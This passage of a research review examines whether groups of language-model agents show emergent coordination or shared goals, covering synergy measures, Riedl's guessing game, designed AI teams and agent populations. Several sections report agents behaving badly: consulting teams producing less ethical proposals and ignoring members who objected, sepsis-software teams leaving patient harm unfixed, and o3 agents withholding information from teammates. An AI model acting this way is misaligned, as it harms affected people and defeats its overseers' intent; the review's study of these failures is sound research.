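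The most detailed attempt is Christoph Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, which looks for synergy in groups of language-model agents playing a guessing game.

### Splitting information into parts

Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*:

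I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*).

Suppose the planner and the checker each approve half of all orders, independently. A quarter of orders then go through, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The outcome is certain if the planner rejects an order, and as uncertain as a coin toss if the planner approves it. Knowing the planner's vote therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, which means the vote carries 0.31 bits of information about the outcome. The checker's vote also carries 0.31 bits, and the two votes together carry all 0.81.

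Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain how to divide this total into unique information, which only one particular member provides, redundant information, which either member provides alone, and synergy, which only the two together provide:

- planner's information (0.31) = planner's unique + redundant
- checker's information (0.31) = checker's unique + redundant
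- joint information (0.81) = planner's unique + checker's unique + redundant + synergy

There are three equations and four unknowns, so the analyst has to define one of the parts. A common choice sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the amounts of information the two members each carry alone. Here that is 0.31 bits, leaving 0.50 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas use a different definition for the same case and get 0.31 bits of synergy. If no part can be negative, the equations only limit the synergy to between 0.19 and 0.50 bits.

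### Three scores for a group

Riedl's scores concern prediction over time. *X*ᵢ is agent *i*'s guess in one round, *V* is the gap between the group's total and its target, and a prime marks the next round's value. Riedl sorts each variable's values into two equally common categories, high and low, to keep the calculations manageable with little data.

- Pairwise synergy is the synergistic part of I(*X*ᵢ, *X*ⱼ; *X*ᵢ′, *X*ⱼ′). It measures what two agents' present guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses that neither reveals alone. The group's score is the median over all pairs.
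- The group-signal score is I(*V*; *V*′) − Σₖ I(*X*ₖ; *V*′). It is positive if the group's present error predicts its next error better than the members' separate predictions added together.
- The triplet gain is *G*₃ = *I*₃ − max *I*₂. Here *I*₃ is the information that three agents' guesses jointly carry about the group's next error, and max *I*₂ is the most that any two of the three carry. A positive gain means that no pair is enough. The group's score is again a median, over all triplets.

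The group-signal score penalises agreement heavily. Suppose ten agents always make the same guess, and the total alternates predictably between high and low. The group's error carries 1 bit about the next round, but so does each member's guess, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for this by adding back information that the sum over members counts more than once. Their first correction adds nine times the information that all ten members share, which raises the score to 0. They developed the method on flocks, where the uncorrected score can miss emergence as the group gets larger.

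Estimates of mutual information from short records tend to be too high, so a positive score means little until the analyst compares it with a null baseline. Riedl creates two such baselines by shuffling the real guesses.

- The row shuffle takes the guesses from each round and reassigns them to members at random. The group's totals stay the same, but any lasting roles disappear, such as one agent always guessing low.
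- The column shuffle changes the order of the rounds. The appendix describes moving blocks of rounds, with all the members' guesses in a block staying together. This disrupts the sequence of events but leaves each round's combination of guesses intact.

For most of the main results, Riedl removes each agent's linear trend over time, then subtracts the median score of the column-shuffled data from the real score.

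### The guessing game

*The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups* (Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, 2023) used the original version of the game to study how people divide up roles. In Riedl's version, ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

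The instructions recommend binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. This works well for one player but badly for ten identical ones. Suppose the target is 55, as in an example on Riedl's project page.

| Round | Every agent's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | Too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | Too high |
| 3 | 6 | 60 | Too high |
| 4 | 3 | 30 | Too low |
| 5 | 4 | 40 | Too low |
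| 6 | 5 | 50 | Too low |

Each agent has now learned that 5 is too low and 6 is too high, and there is no whole number in between. If they all switch back and forth, the total alternates between 50 and 60 and never reaches 55. They would succeed if five agents guessed 5 and the other five guessed 6, but they would have to settle into these different roles without communicating.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, 200 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and the advice about binary search. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, agents received personas and were told to think about what the others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust to complement the group.

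### What the scores showed

| Result | Plain | Persona | Told to think about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-signal score above baseline? | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p < 0.001) | Yes (p = 0.02) |
| Groups with individually significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triplet information (*I*₃) above baseline? | No (p = 0.97) | No (p = 0.85) | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Triplet gain (*G*₃) | Slightly positive (p = 0.03) | About zero | About zero |

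Both synergy measures were above baseline overall, but weakest among agents told to think about the other agents. After correction for the baseline, pairwise synergy in that condition was only marginally significant (p = 0.099). Unlike in the other groups, three members' guesses helped predict the group's next error, but the triplet gain was about zero, so the best pair predicted it about as well as all three. Riedl concludes that the agents had aligned with a common signal, which makes the group's behaviour stable but largely redundant. More of these groups also had members with lasting differences in how they guessed.

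Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl estimated that the instruction to think about others raised success by 3.4 percentage points by increasing synergy, with an interval from about zero to 7 (p = 0.053).

That estimate is also hard to interpret because a game ends when the group succeeds, so failing groups play longer and have more time to develop synergy. To make the groups comparable, Riedl measured synergy only in the first ten rounds. About 23% of groups had finished by then, and Riedl reweighted the others to compensate. This is reasonable, but the result depends on how well the weights account for the missing groups.

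Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per condition.

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, told to think about others | Triplet information significant when pooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | Yes |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | No |

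Pairwise synergy was significant for all four models in a pooled test, but the group-signal score was significant only for Llama 70B and Qwen3. For three of the four models, groups did worse when told to think about others than when given only personas. Triplet information isn't a sign of competence, since it was significant for the small Llama model, whose groups mostly failed. These groups usually failed because they kept alternating between too high and too low. That pattern is easy to predict, which may be why their triplet information was significant.

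### How can 3.5% be highly significant?

When Riedl tested the GPT-4.1 groups one at a time, about 3.5% had a group-signal score with a p-value below 0.05, which is less than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Yet the pooled test across all groups gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both can be true because the pooled test, Fisher's method, uses every p-value, not just those below 0.05. It calculates −2 Σ ln *p*. For 600 groups, the expected value by chance is about 1,200, with a standard deviation of 49. If every group had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant individually, but the sum would be about 1,931, which is 15 standard deviations higher. The pooled result therefore suggests that many groups were slightly above their baselines, not that a few were far above.

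The distribution of scores fits this explanation. After Riedl removed time trends and subtracted the baseline, the median score was 0.073, but at least a quarter of the groups still scored below zero. Each game provides only a short record, so a small effect would rarely be significant in a single group.

Pooling also makes the test more sensitive to small errors in the baseline. If shuffling removes something unrelated to coordination, such as an agent's tendency to repeat itself, every group will score slightly too high. With 600 groups, this error alone could produce a tiny p-value. The result therefore depends on whether shuffling removes only coordination.

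### Could agents that never interact pass?

The column shuffle, as the appendix describes it, doesn't preserve everything else. Suppose two agents in separate laboratories each choose high or low, and each repeats its last choice 90% of the time. Each agent's present choice carries 0.53 bits about the pair's next choices, and together they carry 1.06 bits. If redundancy is defined as the smaller of the two agents' amounts, 0.53 bits count as redundant, even though the agents provide information about different things, and the remaining 0.53 bits count as synergy. The definition in Riedl's main analysis gives the same result here.

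The shuffle lowers the score because it breaks up many of the repetitions. With blocks of two rounds, the shuffled score in a long record is about 0.14 bits, which leaves the pair 0.39 bits above baseline. The two agents therefore appear to have synergy when they only have habits. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that unrelated sources can count as redundant under this definition of redundancy. They now recommend first checking the software on simple cases with known answers, including one in which the target is a copy of the sources.

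The group-signal score has a similar problem because a total depends on all its parts. Ten agents that never interact can still score above zero if they tend to repeat themselves. If each agent's guesses are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.8 with its own previous guess, and both guesses and totals are sorted into high and low, the total carries 0.27 bits about the next total, while each agent's guess carries only 0.019. The score is then 0.27 − (10 × 0.019) = 0.08 bits. Habit may also have affected the Qwen3 results. These agents often got stuck reasoning in circles, so Riedl told them to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once.

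Shared changes over time can also cause false alarms. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer entropy, a related measure of whether one agent's past helps predict another's next action. They applied it to pairs of learning agents from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other. Because all the agents explored less as training went on, the test found influence in nearly 100% of pairs when it used an ordinary shuffle. Shuffling only within short periods of training cut this to between 5% and 6% in two games, close to the intended 5%, but the rate was still 9.8% in a version with four learners.

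Riedl's agents also change predictably, since binary search makes large jumps at first and small ones later. Removing a linear trend doesn't remove this pattern. As a further check, Riedl simulated agents that only carry out binary search and subtracted their behaviour from the real guesses. The group-signal score stayed above baseline. But when Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two, the result for pairwise synergy depended on the correction. With linear trends removed, synergy was significant in the plain and persona conditions but not among agents told to think about others (p = 0.99). With binary search removed, it was significant only among those agents (p = 0.025). Riedl considers the second correction stricter and takes this as evidence that only the instruction to think about others produces real complementarity. That may be right, but it rests on one moderately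 small p-value among many tests.

A more direct control would use artificial groups made by taking one agent from each of ten real groups. These agents have the same habits and the same pattern of large jumps followed by small ones, but they never played together. If the artificial groups scored as highly as the real ones, the real groups' scores would not be evidence of interaction.

### Agents following the same signal

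All ten agents receive the same feedback, so they might be related only because each reacts to it. This would probably produce mainly redundancy, but it could also produce mainly synergy. *Statistical Dark Matter* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) proves that redundancy is at least as large as synergy when several variables depend on a single common cause and are otherwise independent. *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (Abril-Bermúdez and colleagues, 2026) also proves that a shared environment can't produce predominantly synergistic behaviour if its effect on each part stays the same, but it can if its effect changes over time.

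In the guessing game, the effect of the feedback changes between rounds. "Too high" moves an agent from 25 to 12 in the first round but may move it only from 6 to 5 later. Shared feedback could therefore contribute to the synergy that Riedl measured, although these theorems concern simpler systems and don't show how much it contributes.

To test whether the synergy depends on the agents influencing each other, a tester could give ten new agents the recorded feedback from an earlier game, regardless of what they guess. The agents would still share a signal, but their guesses could no longer affect one another through it. Any synergy that remained would come from their separate reactions to the signal, and any that disappeared would have depended on their mutual influence.

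### Why synergy doesn't identify a goal

A synergy score can't show what a group is trying to do, because mutual information measures how well one thing predicts another, not whether the outcome is good or bad for anyone. A team that always succeeds and a team that always fails get the same score if they are equally predictable in the same way.

In Riedl's experiment, the target doesn't affect the calculation. Riedl subtracts an equal share of the target from every guess, but that share is constant within a game, so subtracting it doesn't change which guesses count as high or low. A group whose total stayed near the wrong number could therefore score as well as one closing in on the right number. The abstract describes the third condition as showing "goal-directed complementarity", but the scores support only "complementarity". Riedl supplied the goal by instructing every agent, in every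 condition, to help the group reach the target.

Synergy is also too common to be a sign of agency. Liardi and colleagues drew systems at random from broad families of probability distributions and found that synergy outweighs redundancy in almost all large systems. Among systems of eight normally distributed variables, they needed more than a thousand draws to find one in which redundancy was greater. They don't claim that real systems are like random ones, but a group can have synergy without having a goal.

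A group can also have a goal without much synergy. Suppose all three members of the purchasing team can see from the same spending plan how much the team has left to spend. Any one member's orders might then reveal nearly everything about next week's spending. The members' information would be highly redundant, but the team could still pursue its goal and adapt to new budget rules. Redundancy could even help, because the team would still have the plan if it lost a member. Riedl and Rosas note more generally that redundant information survives the loss of a part, while the failure of a single part can destroy synergy. A group that reliably keeps to its goal when its members change may therefore show less synergy than one that loses its goal.

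The opposite can happen too, as with the two agents whose choices look random separately but always win together. A tester who measured synergy would know to look at the pair, but would still have to change the reward to find its goal. For the purchasing team, splitting the information into parts could similarly suggest which explanation to test next. If the planner's messages predict the team's spending and the other members add nothing, the planner may be directing the team. If every member predicts it equally well, they may be copies with the same habit. If only a combination predicts it, the manager should find out how that combination works.

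Measuring synergy also doesn't identify the mechanism that produced it. The review *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) stresses that synergy in a group's behaviour doesn't imply that three or more members interact directly. Riedl and Rosas distinguish synergy in observed behaviour from synergy under intervention, and advise researchers to change the agents' roles, instructions or connections before drawing causal conclusions. Riedl randomised the prompts, so the experiment shows that the instructions changed the groups' statistics, but not that the agents responded to one another as the instructions suggested.

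### Other measures, and tests that change the information

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of Riedl's experiment. Other researchers have applied information theory to groups of agents in different ways.

Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026), in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, measure the mutual information between each pair of agents' internal activity, then divide the agents into two groups so as to cut the fewest strong links. In simulations with small learning agents, the method recovered the coalitions the researchers had built in, and it did not group agents together just because they behaved similarly. For language models, however, they used different positions in a single model's text as stand-ins for agents, so they have not yet tested the method on a real team. They also point out that a strong link may come from a common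 input rather than from interaction. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) adapts mutual information to the meaning of text, and includes a version of the split into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. A tester could apply it to a team's messages without first sorting them into high and low.

Another approach is to decide in advance which member knows what. *PACE* (2026), a study of when extra agents are worth adding, points out that communication can't add information if every agent starts with the same evidence. Agents with different evidence can gain from communicating, but only if they share that evidence and use it. In one of the study's tests, the agents revealed all their private criteria in only 6% of cases.

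*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) used split information to test whether agents use what others leave behind. Four agents had access to the same store of notes, but the instructions described it as each agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation. In one run, one agent could work out that its half was 34 and the other that its half was 39, but both had to report the product, 1,326.

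With a shared store, both agents found the right answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. With private stores that otherwise worked the same way, they never did. This comparison shows that sharing the store made the difference, which a measure of synergy in the agents' records could not have shown. GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's note in 50 of 50 runs, but in only 1 of 50 after the researchers removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions.

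An agent can read a note without acting on it. In the same run, a third agent had a separate problem whose answer was 52. Under the name it had used for its own answer, it found another agent's answer of 77, decided that 77 was wrong, and submitted 52. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore distinguish information that reaches an agent from information that changes its behavior, and use interventions to detect the second kind.

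The experiment also shows that agents can hold information jointly without sharing a goal. The two agents with half a calculation each could succeed only by combining what they knew, but each agent's goal was to finish its own task, whether or not the other finished.

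## What have tests found in designed teams of language-model agents?

In a designed team, someone gives the members roles and a task. Most experiments on such teams compare the team with a single agent that runs the same model on the same task, and don't look for a group goal. A difference in results shows that organising the work as a team mattered, but not that the team had a different goal.

### More profitable and less ethical

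*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. Ten tasks asked for a consulting proposal, such as a plan to raise a bank's profits, and drew on cases in which US federal agencies had acted against companies. The other two asked for software, either to recommend news articles or to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each task, business success conflicted with ethics. A language model graded the proposals on business value and on ethics, using the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models as the ethical standard. The software was scored on its results on new data.

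With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher on business and lower on ethics in all three settings, with both scored from 0 to 1. Working as a team raised the business score of consulting proposals by 0.55 and lowered their ethics score by 0.48. For the sepsis software, the business score rose by 0.16 and the ethics score fell by 0.15.

Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a perfect ethics score, but this explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in consulting. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also found the teams' proposals less ethical, scoring them 0.38 on average against 0.72 for single agents. Each consulting scenario was run 15 times and each software task 50 times, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The model's dispositions can't fully explain them either, because the single agent had the same ones. But one member of a team could still be responsible,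 such as the communications director who wrote the proposal that the graders read in the consultancies.

The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in consulting (0.05) and in the sepsis task (0.01), but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. Claude Sonnet 4 had large gaps like those of Opus 4.1. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with two GPT models, though GPT-5-mini teams had trouble even sending emails in the right format.

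### What happened to the objectors

Some of the consultancies behaved as if they were defending a goal. When a member refused to help or raised an ethical concern, the others often ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. A collective agent that wanted profit might do this, but so might members who each write only to whoever helps them finish their own part.

A tester could tell these explanations apart by adding a member who objects that the proposal isn't profitable enough. A group that wants profit should listen to this objection, but members who just want to get on with their work should ignore it too.

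Shen and colleagues favour an explanation based on how teams divide work. Members with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but members with narrow roles, such as making financial projections, did not. In the news task, most single agents combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for headlines in capital letters. Teams almost never included such safeguards. In one run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out that the two conflicted.

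### Neglect or a common goal?

*Aligning AI Teams* tests this explanation on the same two software tasks. A project manager divides the work among eight coders, who all run the same Claude model. The sepsis software should catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost of care to at most $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, so the budget covers only 14 treatments per 100 patients, but 28 of the 100 have sepsis. The team therefore has to decide which target to miss and by how much.

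Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. But in the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. The two scores measure different things, so the sizes of the gaps aren't comparable across tasks, but the change in the models' ranking is hard to explain by a stable preference for business results.

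Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. The proposed mechanism is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the finished software, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference by 84%, to 3.9 points.

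This is weaker evidence for neglect than it appears. Adjusting only for testing and noticing still leaves a difference of 16.8 points, so most of the reduction comes from whether an agent tried to fix the problem. A team that preferred to save money would also notice missed cases and leave them unfixed. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final result, which may have influenced its judgements. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

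The remedies provide better evidence, because the experimenters chose which teams received them.

| Arrangement in the sepsis task | Gain in safety score over the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
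| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead is a coder who is responsible for the whole system and has permission to change any file. The manager writes the safety document before dividing up the work. Having members review each other's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

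If the other members had been pursuing low costs together, they would have had a reason to undo the lead's changes. Instead, one responsible member brought the team up to the single agent's level on average, though the effect varied across models. This fits neglect better than a common goal. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the lead had open authority and a collective agent might have accepted the appointment as a new instruction. Secretly asking one coder to improve safety would be a harder test.

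Another test would be to swap the two costs, so that treatment costs $500 and discharge $4,000. A team that wants to save money would then treat almost everyone, while a team in which no agent oversees the whole system would probably keep missing cases, at great expense.

Members may also give too much weight to their own roles. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a verifier that accepts only answers beyond doubt, even when this harms the team's task. Such a member is pursuing a goal other than the group's. For now, neglect and narrow roles explain the shift towards business results at least as well as a collective goal does, and with fewer assumptions.

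### Many agents or one coordinator?

The members of the teams above all worked on one task. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each member its own user and did not instruct it to look after the group. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user. The users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for adding changes to a software project before its release, or a group order or booking. The table shows results for teams whose members could communicate.

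| What the users share | Measure | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software queue | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In group orders and bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

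The coordinator is a real version of the one-agent model that Jørgensen and colleagues compare with a group. If the team acted as one agent seeking the most total value, it should make similar choices to the coordinator, as well as get similar scores. Their choices differed in the software queue, where coordinators handled the more valuable of two changes first in 97% to 100% of pairs, compared with 19% to 49% for teams. A random order would get 50% of pairs right, so assuming that the team ranks changes by value doesn't help to predict what it will do.

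The teams didn't always reach efficient bargains either. When they shared a computing budget, larger teams scored lower, and their lower scores were associated with spending on jobs that never finished. If another user could have finished a job with that money, the outcome wasn't Pareto-efficient. Many members also did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16.

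Some failures had more to do with missing information than with conflicting aims. In group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the purchase had almost always been sent the request, but it had the message in its context only 47% to 67% of the time. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that made the agent read its messages before paying. The request then succeeded in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the check.

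Clear instructions can also raise a team's success rate above a coordinator's. In the clinic, the Opus 5 team's success rose from 71% to 95% when every agent was told to book a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and finish booking before ending the call. The ordinary coordinator reached 84%. This result shows only that better rules for each member can improve a group's performance.

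### The same instruction, but not the same goal

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model different information that the others needed to complete paid tasks. Sending information cost nothing, and the researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple script completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by always requesting information, answering requests and submitting finished work. Teams of Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 79% as many, teams of o3-mini 50%, and teams of the more capable o3 only 17%.

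To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3 teams reached 95% of the script's total. When the system made the requests and left the answers to the agents, the teams reached only 15%. The researchers conclude that o3 could do the work but withheld information.

The second figure may overstate how unwilling some models are. Teams of o3-mini fell from 50% in normal play to 17% when the system made their requests, although they had answered 95% of requests in normal play. Automating part of a team's work shouldn't make the team perform worse, so the automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved.

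A small bonus for each truthful answer improved results for the models that withheld information. This is evidence against a common goal, because a single agent trying to maximise the group's revenue would have shared the information without the bonus. The result also shows that identical models with identical instructions need not act as one agent. All eight models in the study date from 2025, so current models may cooperate better.

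### Why ability and performance are not goals

*Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for a general level of ability in groups, similar to general intelligence in people. It tested 108 groups of three, five or eight agents on commonsense reasoning, mathematics, games, coding and writing. Each agent answered a question, saw some of the others' answers and revised its own. Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for 66.3% of the variation in their scores, compared with 43% in an earlier study of human groups.

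Like any performance score, this factor measures how well a group achieves goals that the testers set, not which goals the group would pursue on its own. It also doesn't show that a group is more than its members. Its two best predictors were the members' average ability and whether the most capable members had the most connections, so a group may score highly mainly because one strong member is well placed to influence the rest.

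Doing better than a single agent isn't evidence of a common goal either. In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, covering nine models and six sets of tasks, with the same prompts, tools and computing budget. The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did. Above a certain level of single-agent performance, extra agents were unlikely to improve the result. This rule held in 94% of the cases used to check it.

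An earlier version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) gives results for each kind of team. In financial analysis, teams with a central coordinator did best, outperforming a single agent by 80.8%. Teams whose members never communicated still did about 57% better than a single agent, because several agents worked on the problem separately and the software joined their answers, so most of the gain required no interaction. In a planning game based on Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. These teams split short sequences of steps into unnecessary subtasks.

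Changing how agents work together can also reverse a team's disadvantage. On a set of 47 programming problems, each requiring two related features, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26, while two agents working as equals solved 13. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a system that turns recurring problems into rules for the team, and with it two agents running the same model solved 28. The model and the task were the same in all three cases, so the differences in score reflect the working arrangements, not the pair's goals.

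### Changing the members or the goal

Du and colleagues used the same system for one of the few experiments that replace every member of a team. They gave new agents a new software project and no record of what earlier agents had done. The new agents' software passed 25.4% of the tests without inherited rules, 34.6% when the agents received an earlier team's rules as text, and 41.2% when the surrounding software also enforced those rules.

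A team's way of working can therefore outlast all its members, which is part of what Pettit requires of a group agent. But most of the rules these teams adopted were about things like reviewing and releasing code, and the experimenters supplied the goal. The extra benefit of enforcement also suggests that some of the continuity lies in the software around the agents.

Shen and colleagues told varying numbers of members in 90 randomly generated consultancies to ignore ethics and gave the rest ordinary instructions. Proposals became more ethical and less profitable as more members had ordinary instructions. If a team had a fixed goal of its own, the other members should have offset at least some of this effect. The result looks more like a mixture of the members' separate instructions than a fixed team goal, although a collective agent could also have formed its goal from those instructions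 at the start.

A better test would change the goal while the team is working. *When the Plan Changes* (Kim, Agichtein and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated relief operation built to do this. Partway through, the priority can switch from repairing a water network to delivering bottled water, members can leave or join, and messages can arrive late. The simulation records whether an agent that continues with the old work has heard about the change. This matters because an uninformed agent may still share the team's goal.

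Most of the agents in these experiments were scripts. A team of three copies of a small language model failed all three runs even when nothing changed, so its failures after a change are weak evidence about its ability to adapt. In a later comparison, one language model worked with two scripted partners. Its successes rose from one out of four to four out of four when a rule made it pass on news before continuing its own work. This shows that the rule can work, but not that a team would adapt without it.

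*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a similar experiment on single agents. Each agent received a new goal but still had the record of earlier work towards the opposite one. The two goals were profit and the environment. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, but a version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons at length before acting usually switched to the new one. To adapt this for a team, a tester could reverse every member's instructions and vary whether the shared files still describe the old goal.

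Jørgensen and colleagues suggest combining their causal test with existing measures of goal-directedness to look for group goals in language-model teams. This remains a proposal. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published any of these tests on a designed team made up entirely of capable language models:

- changing the conditions so that a suspected group goal requires different joint behaviour, then comparing the team's response with a one-agent model's prediction
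- scoring the team's joint policy for a goal that nobody gave it, and comparing that score with the members' separate scores
- checking whether the team's joint choices satisfy GARP
- moving control of a budget from one member to another while keeping everything else the same
- secretly giving one member a conflicting instruction and measuring how much the others compensate

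## What has been found in large, loosely organised populations of agents?

Nobody organised the populations in this section as teams. Some agents met in random pairs to play a game, some used a social platform for AI agents, and some discovered each other during an evaluation at OpenAI. A group goal in such a population would be especially striking because no designer would have supplied it.

### Conventions that nobody planned

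A population can settle on a common habit without any member trying to create one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) showed this with a naming game. The software repeatedly picks two of 24 agents at random, and each chooses one of ten letters. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its own last five turns, but nobody tells it that it belongs to a population.

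With all four models tested, the whole population ended up using one letter, and populations of 200 also reached agreement. Populations settled on some letters far more often than others, even when the agents had shown no preference on their first turn.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters. After one turn, agents treated the letters alike, nearly always keeping one that had matched and dropping one that hadn't. By the third turn, they no longer did. In one case, agents with a certain history chose M 85% of the time, while agents with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated meetings then turned this small asymmetry into a strong tendency for the population to settle on M.

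### How group size changes the outcome

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar game in groups of two to about 10,000 agents. Each agent chose between two words, such as "her" and "his". When two agents' choices matched, each gained 100 points, and when they differed, each lost 50. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own total.

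Because running thousands of language models at once would cost too much, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five turns. They checked that simulations based on these probabilities closely matched groups of real models, then used the probabilities to simulate large groups.

They tested four models on eleven pairs of words. In groups of 24, interaction could change the members' initial preferences in three ways.

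- It could amplify them. Agents that leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" formed groups that leaned further the same way.
- It could create a preference. Agents with no preference between "White" and "African" formed groups that favoured "African".
- It could reverse them. Agents that preferred "straight" to "gay" formed groups that usually settled on "gay". With Llama 3.1, this happened only in groups of six or more.

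Larger groups were also more predictable. The table shows how often groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" instead of "White".

| Group size | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | About 100% |

In a small group, a word that gains an early lead by chance soon fills every agent's memory. These chance effects average out in a large group, so the outcome depends on how the model responds to each history. The group size at which the outcome became certain varied from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, large Llama groups often failed to settle on either "old" or "young".

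The "misalignment" in the title means a gap between what members prefer and what the group settles on, not a conflict with human values. Every group consisted of copies of one model, so mixed populations may behave differently. Even so, the results show that testing a small group can be misleading when the plan is to deploy a large one. For example, a test with five Llama agents would have predicted the wrong word for a group of six.

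### Is a shared convention a goal?

If a thousand agents settle on the same word every time, that doesn't show that they have that word as a goal, because the ball in the bowl settles just as reliably. A tester again has to name a possible goal, then change the conditions so that pursuing it would require different behaviour.

Ashery and colleagues let a population of agents settle on one of two words, then introduced agents that always used the other. A large enough minority of these agents made everybody else switch, while a smaller one left the population divided. The minority had to be larger to displace a word that populations tended to favour. Agents that copy whatever has recently worked would produce the same results, so the results don't show that the population had a goal of keeping everyone on its word.

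Removing the newcomers after the switch would be more informative. If the group wanted the old word, it should go back to it, but if the agents only want to match their partners, they should keep the new one, since by then their memories contain nothing else.

The goal might instead be agreement itself. A tester could check this by announcing that mismatches now earn points and matches lose them. A group that valued agreement would keep its common word, while agents that wanted points would abandon it.

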